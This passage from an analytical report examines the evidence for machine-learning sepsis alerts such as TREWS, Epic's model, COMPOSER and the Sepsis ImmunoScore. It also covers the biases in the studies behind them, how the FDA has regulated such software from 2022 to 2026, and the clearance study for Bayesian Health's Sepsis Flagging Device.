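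Sjövall and Persson (2022), in the *41st International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, describe a larger trial of a machine-learning alert in 305 intensive-care patients in Malmö, Sweden. The algorithm ran for every patient, but staff saw its alerts for only one group. The main aim was to measure how accurately the algorithm predicted sepsis when the alerts could not affect the outcome. The trial was not designed to detect a difference in deaths.

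Two trials in emergency departments, both reported in the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, measured how quickly patients received antibiotics. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomised 598 patients with sepsis at one US hospital. For 285 of them, a predictive model displayed a flag in the record and the system notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours with standard care. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for standard care. Because the trial tested the flag and the pharmacist notification together, it could not measure the effect of the flag alone.

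The other was a cluster trial, in which Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) randomised groups of patients at a Thai hospital. They compared 256 patients with sepsis who had a machine-learning alert with 318 who did not. With the alert, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it. The median time from triage to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter with the alert, at 46 minutes instead of 50. The hospital already treated sepsis quickly, which left little for an alert to improve.

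For their review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025) searched for studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency departments up to June 2025. Of the 11 studies they included, only the Thai trial was randomised. They attribute an effect on deaths to only two, both non-randomised, one of which is the TREWS study.

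The strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from a much simpler tool, which used the quick SOFA score and no machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2024) reports the SCREEN trial, which tested the alert on 60,055 patients in 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

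SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial. All wards began without the alert, and groups of them switched it on in random order until every ward had it. After adjustment, patients in wards with the alert were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). They were also more likely to get a lactate test and fluids after an alert. *Clostridioides difficile* infections and the use of dialysis increased, which are signs of possible harm.

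In this design, more of the patients with the alert come from the later months of the trial, so anything else that changed over time can distort the result. Arabi and colleagues adjusted for time, but the trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospital death rates changed quickly and for many reasons. Even so, SCREEN is better evidence about deaths than any study of TREWS, because of its size and the random order in which the alert was launched. It was published after the period covered by the AHRQ review, which found no demonstrated effect of such programmes on adult deaths.

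*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable result for patients who deteriorate for any reason. The year-long trial randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems and covered 60,893 encounters. CONCERN, the machine-learning system tested, uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping, such as extra checks on a patient at night. In the units that used it, the risk of death was 36% lower and stays were about 11% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common, perhaps because staff acted sooner.

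CONCERN deliberately relies on clinicians' behaviour, which Kamran and colleagues identified as a flaw in the Epic model. Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the measurements show it, and the system makes their concern visible to the rest of the team. Such a model can therefore be useful, provided that it alerts someone who does not yet know. The trial did not test a sepsis alert, and its result cannot be applied to TREWS, which targets only sepsis and uses different data.

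### COMPOSER and the problem of counting mild cases

Most hospitals that want to test an alert cannot run a trial, so they compare patients from before and after the alert's launch. The best-known recent example is a comparison for COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego. When a patient's data are too unusual for a reliable prediction, COMPOSER labels the case indeterminate and raises no alarm. Nemati and Shashikumar, who criticised the TREWS study, helped develop COMPOSER.

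Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 adults with sepsis at two of the university's emergency departments between January 2021 and April 2023. The alert went to nurses. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that after the alert was introduced, the in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower, and the share who received the full bundle of sepsis care was 5 points higher. Organ dysfunction also progressed less.

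This design avoids the problem that Nemati and colleagues found in the TREWS study, because it does not group patients by how their doctors responded. But it can overstate an alert's benefit, because an alert makes staff look harder for sepsis and find more mild cases. These patients seldom die, so counting them lowers the death rate even if the alert saves nobody.

A hypothetical hospital has 1,200 patients with sepsis a year. Before it introduces an alert, doctors recognise sepsis in 1,000 of them, of whom 140 die, so the recorded death rate is 14%. They diagnose the other 200, who are only mildly ill, with an ordinary infection, and four of these die. In the year after the hospital switches on the alert, doctors diagnose sepsis in all 1,200. As before, 144 patients die, but the recorded death rate falls to 12%. The alert appears to have cut the rate by two percentage points, about as much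 as in the COMPOSER study.

The same shift would make average organ failure look milder. The shift can happen even when researchers identify sepsis with a computer rule, because an alert can prompt the orders that the rule looks for. The number of patients a definition includes noticeably affects the death rate. At Mass General Brigham, 21.9% of patients who met Medicare's definition died in hospital, compared with 18.7% of those who met the CDC's.

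Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to a before-and-after study of the original Epic model by Cull and colleagues (2023), who reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the alert began. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from billing codes, which are especially likely to change when a hospital runs a campaign about sepsis. A model with the accuracy measured at Michigan or Houston is unlikely to have reduced deaths that much.

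Researchers can look for the problem by checking whether the number of sepsis cases rose after the launch. Wong and colleagues did this for Epic's second version and found no significant change, although the hospitals had already been using the first version. A better safeguard is to count deaths among all patients, with or without a sepsis diagnosis, because relabelling patients cannot change that total. Arabi and colleagues did this in SCREEN.

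Other changes over time could have affected the COMPOSER result. The study began in January 2021, during a severe wave of COVID-19, and ended when the disease was killing far fewer hospital patients. Statistical models can adjust for an existing trend, but they cannot reliably separate the effect of an alert from the effect of a change in the mix of patients at about the same time.

The TREWS mortality study is less vulnerable to such trends, but relabelling could still affect it, because mildly ill patients entered the analysis only if doctors treated them. Al-Juhani and colleagues rated the analyses of both the TREWS and COMPOSER studies at high risk of bias, and the Thai trial at low risk throughout. But their checklist was designed for studies of predictive accuracy, so it is only a rough guide for judging claims about deaths.

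### How TREWS compares

Wong and colleagues note that the AUC of Epic's second version is generally lower than the figures published for TREWS and COMPOSER. These figures do not establish a ranking, because no one tested the systems on the same patients. According to the review *Transforming sepsis management*, the prevalence of sepsis, the case definition and the make-up of the dataset strongly influence such figures. The Mass General Brigham results show how much the definition alone can affect them.

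The timing of the flags matters at least as much. TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis cases at some point in the stay. By the same measure, the original Epic model flagged 79% at Michigan, though few people would consider it nearly as good. The two systems differ more in their false alarms. The Michigan figures imply that the Epic model wrongly flagged about a fifth of patients without sepsis, compared with about 5% for TREWS. TREWS is probably the better detector, but the patients and definitions differed here too. The Sepsis ImmunoScore is even harder to compare, because doctors use it only when they already suspect sepsis.

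Lead times have the same difficulty. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert that came three or four hours before the patient met that definition would still have been three or four hours later than the average time they chose. Clinicians reading a written case may suspect sepsis sooner than doctors on a busy ward, but the gap is wide enough to make any lead over a formal definition a poor measure of usefulness.

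Inaccurate reporting makes the comparisons worse. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) contrasts the Epic model's failure with the success of TREWS, but misreports the AUC of 0.87 as the share of high-risk patients identified and the TREWS mortality study as a trial. Mirugwe attributes much of the difference between the two systems to the clinicians who helped design TREWS, while acknowledging that training data, the definition of sepsis and hospital support also differed. The high response rates at Johns Hopkins fit this explanation, but they don't establish that it accounts for the difference in deaths, because no study has measured both systems' effects on deaths in the same way.

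The randomised trials make it more believable that TREWS saves some lives, because SCREEN suggests that an alert can do so. They give less support to the idea that TREWS's more sophisticated prediction is the reason. SCREEN's alert used the quick SOFA score, a crude test that a nurse can work out at the bedside, and the benefit may have come largely from prompting staff to reassess patients who were getting worse. A hospital choosing between TREWS and a simple alert would need a trial that compared the two and counted deaths among all patients.

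## How sepsis software came under FDA review, 2022 to 2026

By the end of 2018, Johns Hopkins was using TREWS and Epic was selling its first sepsis model, both without FDA clearance. Many AI tools for sepsis reached hospitals this way, as general decision-support software, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). Under US law, their makers could argue that the tools did not need the FDA's permission.

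### The exemption for decision support

In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, exempts some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide how to care for patients. The FDA's current guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four conditions, all of which software must meet to be exempt.

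| Condition | How it applies to a sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments or continuous streams of measurements | Single test results and routine vital signs are allowed, but hourly readings may count as a stream |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results and diagnoses | Largely met, since the alert reads the patient's record |
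| It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not direct it | Disputed, because a flag points to one diagnosis |
| The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software | Disputed, because sepsis leaves little time for a review |

Makers of sepsis software could argue that their products only predicted a risk and left the diagnosis to doctors. Christina Silcox, a digital health researcher at Duke University, told MedTech Dive that people had distinguished prediction from diagnosis and were unsure whether a risk score was a device. The FDA had also interpreted the exemption more generously in its 2019 draft guidance, according to *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump.

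### How the 2022 guidance treated sepsis alerts

The FDA removed most of this uncertainty on 28 September 2022, when it issued the final guidance. Its examples of regulated devices included software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a health professional.

In its 2022 guidance, as transcribed by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, the FDA considered a single conclusion about a patient to be a directive, unlike a list of options for the doctor to weigh. It applied the same reasoning to a risk score for a particular disease, so calling a sepsis tool a predictor no longer helped it qualify for the exemption. The FDA also excluded software for time-critical decisions.

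The FDA's main concern was automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. A doctor may start antibiotics after seeing a sepsis flag without considering other causes, or overlook sepsis because no flag has appeared. The second error is a real danger with a system like TREWS, which was designed to catch about four cases in five. The FDA argued that both errors are more likely when there is little time to think.

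In the FDA's view, showing the reasons for an alert would not solve this, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check them. The interviews at Howard County General support that view, since clinicians there seldom had time to read the list of measurements behind a TREWS alert. But staff at the five Johns Hopkins hospitals confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the flagged encounters they evaluated, so they did not accept every alert. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises companies on FDA rules, told MedTech Dive that the agency seemed to have "a very low view of healthcare professionals".

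Saria welcomed the guidance, although she expected FDA review to delay new products. She said "noise in the market" was hurting credible products, and that a larger role for the FDA would help Bayesian Health. The company had a commercial reason to favour stricter rules, because it already had published studies and many competitors did not.

### Who had to comply

FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets the law, but it is not binding. In 2022, neither Epic's sepsis tool nor the one from Cerner, another maker of record systems, had FDA clearance. The agency told MedTech Dive that it had discretion over when to act and would consider risk. Thompson expected the FDA to apply the guidance to products already on the market.

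The guidance did not address tools that hospitals build for their own use. Thompson pointed out that the FDA has long avoided regulating the practice of medicine, but said companies selling software to several institutions would have to comply. On this reading, Johns Hopkins might have been able to keep using TREWS in its own hospitals without clearance, but Bayesian Health needed clearance to sell its version elsewhere.

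RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for the AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. These rules would be an alternative to treating the models as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

Opponents of the 2022 guidance filed a citizen petition, a formal request for the FDA to change its policy. The agency denied the petition in January 2025, according to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things*.

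### The Sepsis ImmunoScore, April 2024

In 2022, a company seeking clearance for sepsis software had no suitable existing device, or predicate, to compare it with. Prenosis, based in Chicago, therefore used the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA received its application for the Sepsis ImmunoScore in May 2023 and granted it on 2 April 2024. MedTech Dive reported that it was the first AI tool for sepsis the agency had authorised.

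A doctor who suspects sepsis orders the ImmunoScore much like a laboratory test, along with a blood culture. The software uses up to 22 inputs: the patient's age, six vital signs and 15 blood test results. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024), which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, shows that 12 are required. The software can estimate the other ten from the values it has. If a required value is still missing after three and a half hours, the software gives no score.

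Two of the ImmunoScore's required inputs are procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, blood markers that rise during infection or inflammation. The hospitals that supplied Prenosis's data did not routinely measure either, so the company had a laboratory measure them in frozen blood samples. A hospital may need to order extra tests to use the ImmunoScore, while the Bayesian Health device works with whatever is already in the patient's record.

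The score comes from 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of past patients. The software averages their estimates, adjusts the result and converts it to a number from 0 to 100. A score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. Fixed thresholds divide the scores into four risk categories. The software also shows how much each input raised or lowered the score.

Prenosis tested the score on the stored records and blood samples of 746 patients at three hospitals. Three physicians, who did not know the scores, reviewed each patient's record and decided whether the patient had sepsis. The results below cover the 698 patients whom the FDA summary assigns to a risk category.

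| Risk category | Score | Patients | Had sepsis within 24 hours | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 12.2 | 232 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 12.7% | 1.9% |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 36.6% | 8.7% |
| Very high | 87.2 or more | 33 | 69.7% | 18.2% |

The categories separate patients well, with an AUC of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.86). But about 22% of these patients had sepsis, so the results do not apply to a tool that screens everyone.

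The FDA was concerned that a low score could delay treatment, so reviewers checked the outcomes of the seven patients with sepsis who fell into the low-risk category. None died in hospital, and one went to intensive care within 24 hours. The agency concluded that patients whose risk the score underestimated tended to be less severely ill. However, seven patients are too few to rule out serious harm.

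The test had two further weaknesses. The reviewing physicians worked at the hospitals that had treated the patients, although the FDA recommends outside reviewers. When physicians from other hospitals reviewed 70 of the cases, they agreed with the original decision in 68. The FDA summary describes the three test hospitals as independent of those used to develop the algorithm, but it lists all of them except Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston among the hospitals that supplied patients for tuning.

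No doctor used the score to treat these patients, so the study could not show whether it speeds up treatment or saves lives. The FDA authorised the ImmunoScore on evidence of accuracy alone.

### What the special controls require

In its order of 2 April, the FDA (2024) created a device type that later products could join, called "software device to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis". It placed this type in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and set requirements, known as special controls, for every product of the type. The agency wanted to limit the dangers of wrong risk estimates, poor performance in some groups of patients, overreliance by clinicians, and missing or unreliable data.

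| Subject | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Test data | Test the software on patients and records representative of those it will encounter, and keep these separate from the training data |
| Ground truth | Justify the method for deciding which patients truly had sepsis, and describe how reviewers reached their decisions |
| Results | Report measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value, with separate results for hospitals and demographic groups |
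| Missing and altered data | Show how the output changes when inputs are missing or slightly different |
| Human factors | Show that clinicians can use the software safely and interpret its output correctly |
| Labelling | Describe the inputs, the test results, the groups for which it may work less well and the situations in which it may fail |
| After sale | Monitor accuracy in real use, look for the causes of any change and tell users how well the software currently performs |

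The labelling must also warn clinicians not to rely on the output alone or use it to monitor a patient's response to treatment.

These rules address several problems with Epic's original model. A company that identified sepsis cases from billing codes would have to defend that choice. Separate results for each hospital would show buyers how much accuracy varies, and monitoring after sale could reveal a drop in accuracy when a hospital changes how it orders tests. The missing-data tests also matter for Epic's second version, which gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available.

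The controls require makers to justify their performance goals, but the FDA set no minimum sensitivity or PPV. Makers don't have to measure lead time or report accuracy using only predictions from before doctors began to act, so a model that mostly reflects doctors' suspicions could still get good results. They also don't have to show that their software improves patients' outcomes. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* research letter, Lee and co-authors questioned whether rules designed before advanced machine learning was widely available are enough to ensure that such tools are safe and effective.

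### How the ImmunoScore opened the 510(k) route

Once the FDA authorised the ImmunoScore, other companies could use it as a predicate. The agency also required every later product of this type to have a 510(k) before sale.

The FDA had defined the device type broadly enough to allow for alarms, although the ImmunoScore itself gives a single result and, according to the FDA summary, is not intended for continuous monitoring or alerts. Bayesian Health could therefore argue that its continuous monitor belonged to the same type.

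Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) reproduces the company's comparison of its device with the ImmunoScore. The company stressed that both are prescription-only AI programs for identifying patients who have sepsis or may develop it. The FDA accepted that the intended use was the same and cleared the device, even though only the Bayesian Health device screens patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis. The ImmunoScore's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well the Bayesian Health device works. The special controls partly made up for this by requiring Bayesian Health to test its own product on patients.

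### What the Breakthrough designation means

Medical Device Network reports that the TREWS platform held a Breakthrough Device designation before the FDA cleared it. The agency had granted the designation in 2023. The programme is for devices that could treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively. Companies with a designation get more contact with FDA staff while they prepare their evidence, and priority when the agency reviews their application. A designation can also help a device qualify for extra Medicare payments.

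The FDA grants the designation based on what a device might achieve, often before the maker has completed its main study. The designation does not establish that the device works or allow the maker to sell it, and the maker must still meet the usual standard for clearance. The medical reference service epocrates says that Cleveland Clinic, MemorialCare and the University of Rochester piloted the tool "under" the designation. A designation alone does not authorise pilots, though this wording could suggest that the FDA had authorised them.

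### Fourteen months of review

The FDA received Bayesian Health's application on 6 March 2025 and cleared the device on 30 April 2026, 420 days later. The ImmunoScore, the first device of its type, had taken 333 days. Bayesian Health's review took longer even though the company had a predicate and a Breakthrough designation. The company was still sending material to the agency on 27 April, three days before the decision. The published dates do not show how much of the review the FDA spent waiting for the company's answers.

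Saria told MedCity News that Bayesian Health had spent years working with the FDA on how to define sepsis, test the model at different hospitals, assess the risks of missed cases and alert fatigue, and monitor the device after sale. She called clearance "only the floor", because a tool cannot improve outcomes unless it changes what clinicians do.

The clearance does not include a predetermined change control plan, an agreement that lets a company make specified changes to its software without a new application. Bayesian Health will probably need another 510(k) to retrain the model in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This makes the software harder to improve but keeps it closer to the version the FDA reviewed.

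### The 2026 revision and the alerts without clearance

On 6 January 2026, while the FDA was still reviewing Bayesian Health's application, it loosened its guidance on decision support. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) considered it unusual that the agency had not asked for public comment on changes of this size.

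The FDA removed its statement that risk scores automatically fall outside the exemption. It also said it would not enforce device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger, who write about FDA law, generally welcomed lighter regulation of low-risk software but warned that poorly validated risk scores could harm patients.

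These changes made little difference to sepsis alerts. The FDA deleted "time-critical decision-making" from its explanation of one condition, and a corrected version on 29 January removed two leftover references. Urgent alerts still need clearance, although some readers concluded otherwise. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a consultancy's analysis, explains that the agency still regulates software for urgent decisions, but now mainly because clinicians lack time to review the basis for a recommendation. A sepsis alarm also remains among the FDA's listed examples of regulated devices.

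In another example from the revised guidance, the FDA says it does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It will regulate the same software if it predicts such an event within the next 24 hours. The Bayesian Health device predicts sepsis over the same period. Covington, another law firm, also concluded in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision was not a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

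Even after the guidance, the most widely used alerts did not go through FDA review. Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's second sepsis model. MedCity News reported in May 2026 that Bayesian Health was the first company to receive clearance for continuous AI monitoring of sepsis. This implies that hospitals were still using uncleared alerts built into their record systems more than three years after the FDA described such software as a device. Bobby Reddy Jr., the chief executive of Prenosis, complained in 2024 that some companies were breaking the rules by selling AI products without authorisation. His company competes with them, but the guidance supports his view that sepsis alerts need FDA review.

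## The study on which the FDA cleared the device

Bayesian Health described the evidence for its Sepsis Flagging Device in a ten-page summary, which the FDA (2026) published with its decision letter. The main evidence is a study at four hospitals that compared the device's flags with physicians' later judgement of which patients had sepsis. The summary has no results on deaths, how quickly patients received treatment, or how clinicians responded to the flags.

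### What the clearance covers

The device's 115 inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, medications, earlier illnesses, procedures, requests for specialist consultations and the complaint recorded on arrival in the emergency department. The software runs in the cloud and works with any maker's record system.

The FDA cleared the "Sepsis Risk High" flag to help detect sepsis early or predict it up to 24 hours ahead, but not as the sole basis for a diagnosis. Hospitals may use it for adults throughout acute care, in emergency departments, observation units, general wards and intensive care.

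Bayesian Health has not validated the device in four groups:

- children
- patients in labour or on maternity units
- patients who have had surgery in the past 90 minutes
- patients admitted for trauma whose condition is not yet stable

The indications exclude children, but not adults in the other three groups. A hospital that switches the device on for every adult will therefore have to decide what to do about these patients. The device may well give more false alarms for them, because labour, surgery and injury can all raise the heart rate and white blood cell count without infection.

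### How the study identified sepsis

The study covered 7,732 encounters by 7,298 adults at four hospitals. The hospitals belonged to three clinical sites and included academic, urban and suburban ones. They contributed consecutive encounters, so no one could pick the easy cases. The summary describes the patients and hospital practices as representative of the whole United States, but four hospitals are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

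Most hospital patients do not have sepsis, so a computer first screened the 7,732 encounters to spare physicians from reading mostly irrelevant records. It used criteria that infectious-disease physicians had set in advance, and classed an encounter as clearly negative if the record showed no signs of infection and sepsis-related organ dysfunction. Physicians read the remaining records, decided which patients had sepsis and estimated when it had begun. They did not know how the computer had classified each encounter.

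This is a better standard than billing codes, and probably better than the automatic rule that Henry and colleagues used for TREWS. Its weak point is the screening by computer. If the computer wrongly cleared a patient with sepsis, the study counted that patient as non-septic. The device would probably have missed many of the same patients, because it relied on the same records.

Even a few such errors would matter. If the computer had wrongly cleared 30 septic encounters and the device had flagged only five of them, including these cases would lower the device's sensitivity from 79% to 72%. To check for this problem, physicians also reviewed a sample of the encounters that the computer had cleared, but the summary does not report how often they disagreed with the computer. The equivalent document for the predicate, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, gives the result of its check on the reviewers.

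The summary also does not make clear whether the reviewing physicians or the staff treating the patients could see the device's flags. If either group saw them, the flags could have influenced the judgement against which the study tested them.

### Which flags counted

A septic encounter counted as a success if the device raised at least one flag within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so a late flag could count as much as an early one. For example, if a patient's organs began to fail at noon on Monday, a doctor started antibiotics at 2 pm, and the device raised its first flag at 9 am on Tuesday, that would have counted as a correct detection.

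The rule was strict in other respects. If the device flagged a septic patient only on the wrong day, the encounter counted as a miss. A patient without sepsis counted as a false alarm if the device flagged them at least once, even during a stay of several weeks.

The summary does not separate flags raised before the onset of sepsis from those raised after it, or report how many came before doctors began treatment. The study therefore does not support the claim that the system detects sepsis hours earlier than doctors do. The FDA requires makers of this type of device to analyse predictive and diagnostic uses separately. The decision summary for Prenosis's ImmunoScore, as reproduced by Innolitics, includes a separate analysis, but Bayesian Health's public summary does not.

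### What the study found

| Measure | Count | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive percent agreement: septic encounters with a flag within 24 hours of onset | 185 of 233 | 79.4% | 74.2% to 84.6% | Above 80% (missed) |
| Negative percent agreement: non-septic encounters with no flag | 6,715 of 7,499 | 89.5% | 88.8% to 90.2% | Above 80% (met) |
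| Flag-level PPV: flags within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis | 221 of 1,895 | 11.7% | 10.0% to 13.2% | None given |

Bayesian Health calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. It drew patients at random from the study, some more than once, recalculated the results, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the results varied. Drawing whole patients rather than individual flags was the right choice, because several flags for one patient are not independent evidence.

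The device gave no timely flag in 48 of the 233 septic encounters, about one in five, though it may have flagged some of these patients at another point in their stay. It also flagged 784 encounters without sepsis, about one in ten. It flagged the other 185 septic encounters in time, and these made up 19% of the total flagged. The summary does not report this percentage, which would fall to 18% if the device flagged all 48 missed patients at the wrong time.

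Individual flags were right less often, about one time in 8.6. The 784 flagged encounters without sepsis each had at least one flag, so they account for at least 784 of the 1,674 false flags. The other 890 were either repeat flags for the same patients or badly timed flags for patients who did have sepsis. A flag on the third day of treatment for known sepsis counts as false, but a nurse would probably consider it redundant rather than wrong.

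The device raised a manageable number of flags, about 25 for every 100 encounters. They concerned 12 or 13 patients, and about three of the flags were true. At Mass General Brigham, where a similar share of patients had sepsis, Epic's second model flagged 21 of every 100 encounters at a sensitivity of 82%, and 11.4% of the flagged encounters were true cases. That figure should be compared with Bayesian Health's 19%, which also counts encounters, and not with its 11.7%, which counts flags. The Bayesian Health device therefore looks better, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

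Bayesian Health found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race, gender, age or ethnicity, but with only 233 septic encounters, the study could have missed quite large differences. In a group with 40 septic encounters, for instance, the margin of error for sensitivity would be about 12 percentage points either way. The summary also doesn't report results separately for each hospital, or for emergency departments, wards and intensive care, although the study's main aim was to test the device in all three settings.

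The company also tested how the scores changed when the data was imperfect. It altered the inputs slightly, as ordinary measurement error might, and removed some of them at different rates. The device performed as intended, according to the summary, which includes no figures. A hospital that orders few blood tests would therefore find it hard to tell how much less accurate the device would be there.

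### The missed target

Before the study, Bayesian Health set a target for both positive and negative agreement, which was that the lower limit of the confidence interval be above 80%. The device easily met the target for negative agreement. It missed the target for positive agreement, with a lower limit of 74.2% and a central estimate slightly below 80%.

To bring the lower limit of the confidence interval above 80%, the device would have had to flag about 198 of the 233 septic encounters in time, or 85%. It flagged 185. The Johns Hopkins team had set each hospital's TREWS threshold to give a sensitivity of 80%, and a device that truly performed at that level would nearly always fail this test. If Bayesian Health chose its threshold in the same way, the failure was predictable. The study did not show that the device's sensitivity is above 80%, though it may be, since the interval extends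 to 84.6%.

A lower threshold might have allowed the device to meet both targets. It could have flagged about 1,400 non-septic encounters instead of 784 and still met the target for negative agreement. If the extra flags had raised the number of detected cases to 198, only about 12% of flagged encounters would have been true cases, compared with 19% in the study. The device's results would have looked better, but staff would have received more false alarms. This is probably the best argument against treating the missed target as decisive.

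The summary acknowledges the failure but gives a different reason, stating that "the totality of device performance, including flag-level performance" established substantial equivalence to the predicate. The law allows this because a 510(k) applicant has to show equivalence, not meet its own targets. But companies set targets in advance so that nobody can decide afterwards which results count as success. Here, flag-level performance, which had no stated target, helped make up for a measure that missed its target.

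The decision is harder to understand because the FDA's own rules require a maker to justify its performance goals on clinical grounds. If missing more than a fifth of septic patients was clinically unacceptable when Bayesian Health planned the study, the summary should explain why the FDA could accept a result that did not rule out that miss rate, but it does not. The ImmunoScore had met its main targets, which were an AUC above 0.75 and a predictive value that rose clearly with the risk category.

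### Is the device equivalent to the ImmunoScore?

The FDA compared the device's flag-level performance with the ImmunoScore's accuracy and found them substantially equivalent after considering the difference in patients. Doctors already suspected sepsis in every patient in the ImmunoScore's validation study, and about 22% of those patients had it, compared with 3% in the Bayesian Health study. In the ImmunoScore study, 36.6% of patients in the high-risk category and 69.7% in the very high category had sepsis, while only 11.7% of Bayesian Health's flags were correct.

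A likelihood ratio is a fairer comparison because it does not depend directly on prevalence. It is the share of septic patients with a positive result divided by the share of non-septic patients with one. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information. For the Bayesian Health device, the ratio per encounter is 79.4% divided by 10.5%, or 7.6. The ImmunoScore development paper, *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, gives ratios of 2.1 for the high category and 8.3 for the very high category. The table below counts either category as a positive result.

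| | Sepsis Flagging Device | ImmunoScore, high or very high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients or encounters with sepsis | 3% | 22% |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 82% |
| Share without sepsis who had a positive result | 10% | 34% |
| Likelihood ratio | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| PPV per patient or encounter | 19% | 40% |

These figures support the FDA's view that low prevalence explains the lower PPV. At a prevalence of 3%, a tool with the ImmunoScore's ratio of 2.4 would have a PPV of about 7%.

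However, the comparison is biased in favour of the Bayesian Health device. Many of the people it screened had presumably come to hospital with a broken wrist or some other problem that looks nothing like sepsis, and almost any detector would leave them unflagged. The ImmunoScore was tested on patients who all looked as if they might have sepsis, which makes it harder to pick out those who do. The Bayesian Health device would probably have a much lower likelihood ratio in that group. Nobody has published a test of both products on the same patients, so the available figures don't show which is more accurate.

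Basing the equivalence on individual flags is also odd, since the ImmunoScore doesn't produce repeated flags to compare. Results per encounter would have been the natural basis, but those results included the missed target.

The two products appear to do different jobs. About 19% of the encounters flagged by the Bayesian Health device involved sepsis, close to the 22% among patients whose doctors had ordered a blood culture. Sepsis is therefore about as common in the flagged group as in the group for which the ImmunoScore is intended. A reader commenting on PulmCCM, a critical-care website, argued for using TREWS and similar software to select patients for blood tests that measure the body's response to infection. A hospital could try this with the ImmunoScore, although the FDA study did not test that combination.

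The decision also affects later applicants. Innolitics' *SAK · Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis*, a listing of this FDA product category, contained only these two devices in June 2026. The next company with a continuous sepsis monitor can name Bayesian Health's device as its predicate and compare its own results with that device's sensitivity of 79.4% and flag-level PPV of 11.7%.

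### Why 11.7% and 38% measure different things

The 2022 study of TREWS is often cited for its finding that clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. That study and the clearance study counted different things, so the lower figure in the clearance study does not show that the software's accuracy has since fallen by two-thirds.

| Source | What was counted | Who or what decided whether it was sepsis | Share that were sepsis |
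|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS, 2022 | Flagged encounters that a clinician evaluated | The clinician, after seeing the alert | 38% |
| TREWS, 2022 | All flagged encounters | A computer rule applied to the records | 25% |
| Sepsis Flagging Device, 2026 | All flagged encounters | A computer screen and reviewing physicians | About 19% |
| Sepsis Flagging Device, 2026 | Individual flags | The same, with a 24-hour limit either side of onset | 11.7% |

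Suppose a patient develops sepsis on Wednesday and is flagged on Monday, Wednesday and Saturday. In the FDA study, this would have counted as one successful encounter but only one true flag out of three. At Johns Hopkins, it would have counted as one confirmed alert if the doctor had agreed with the software at any point.

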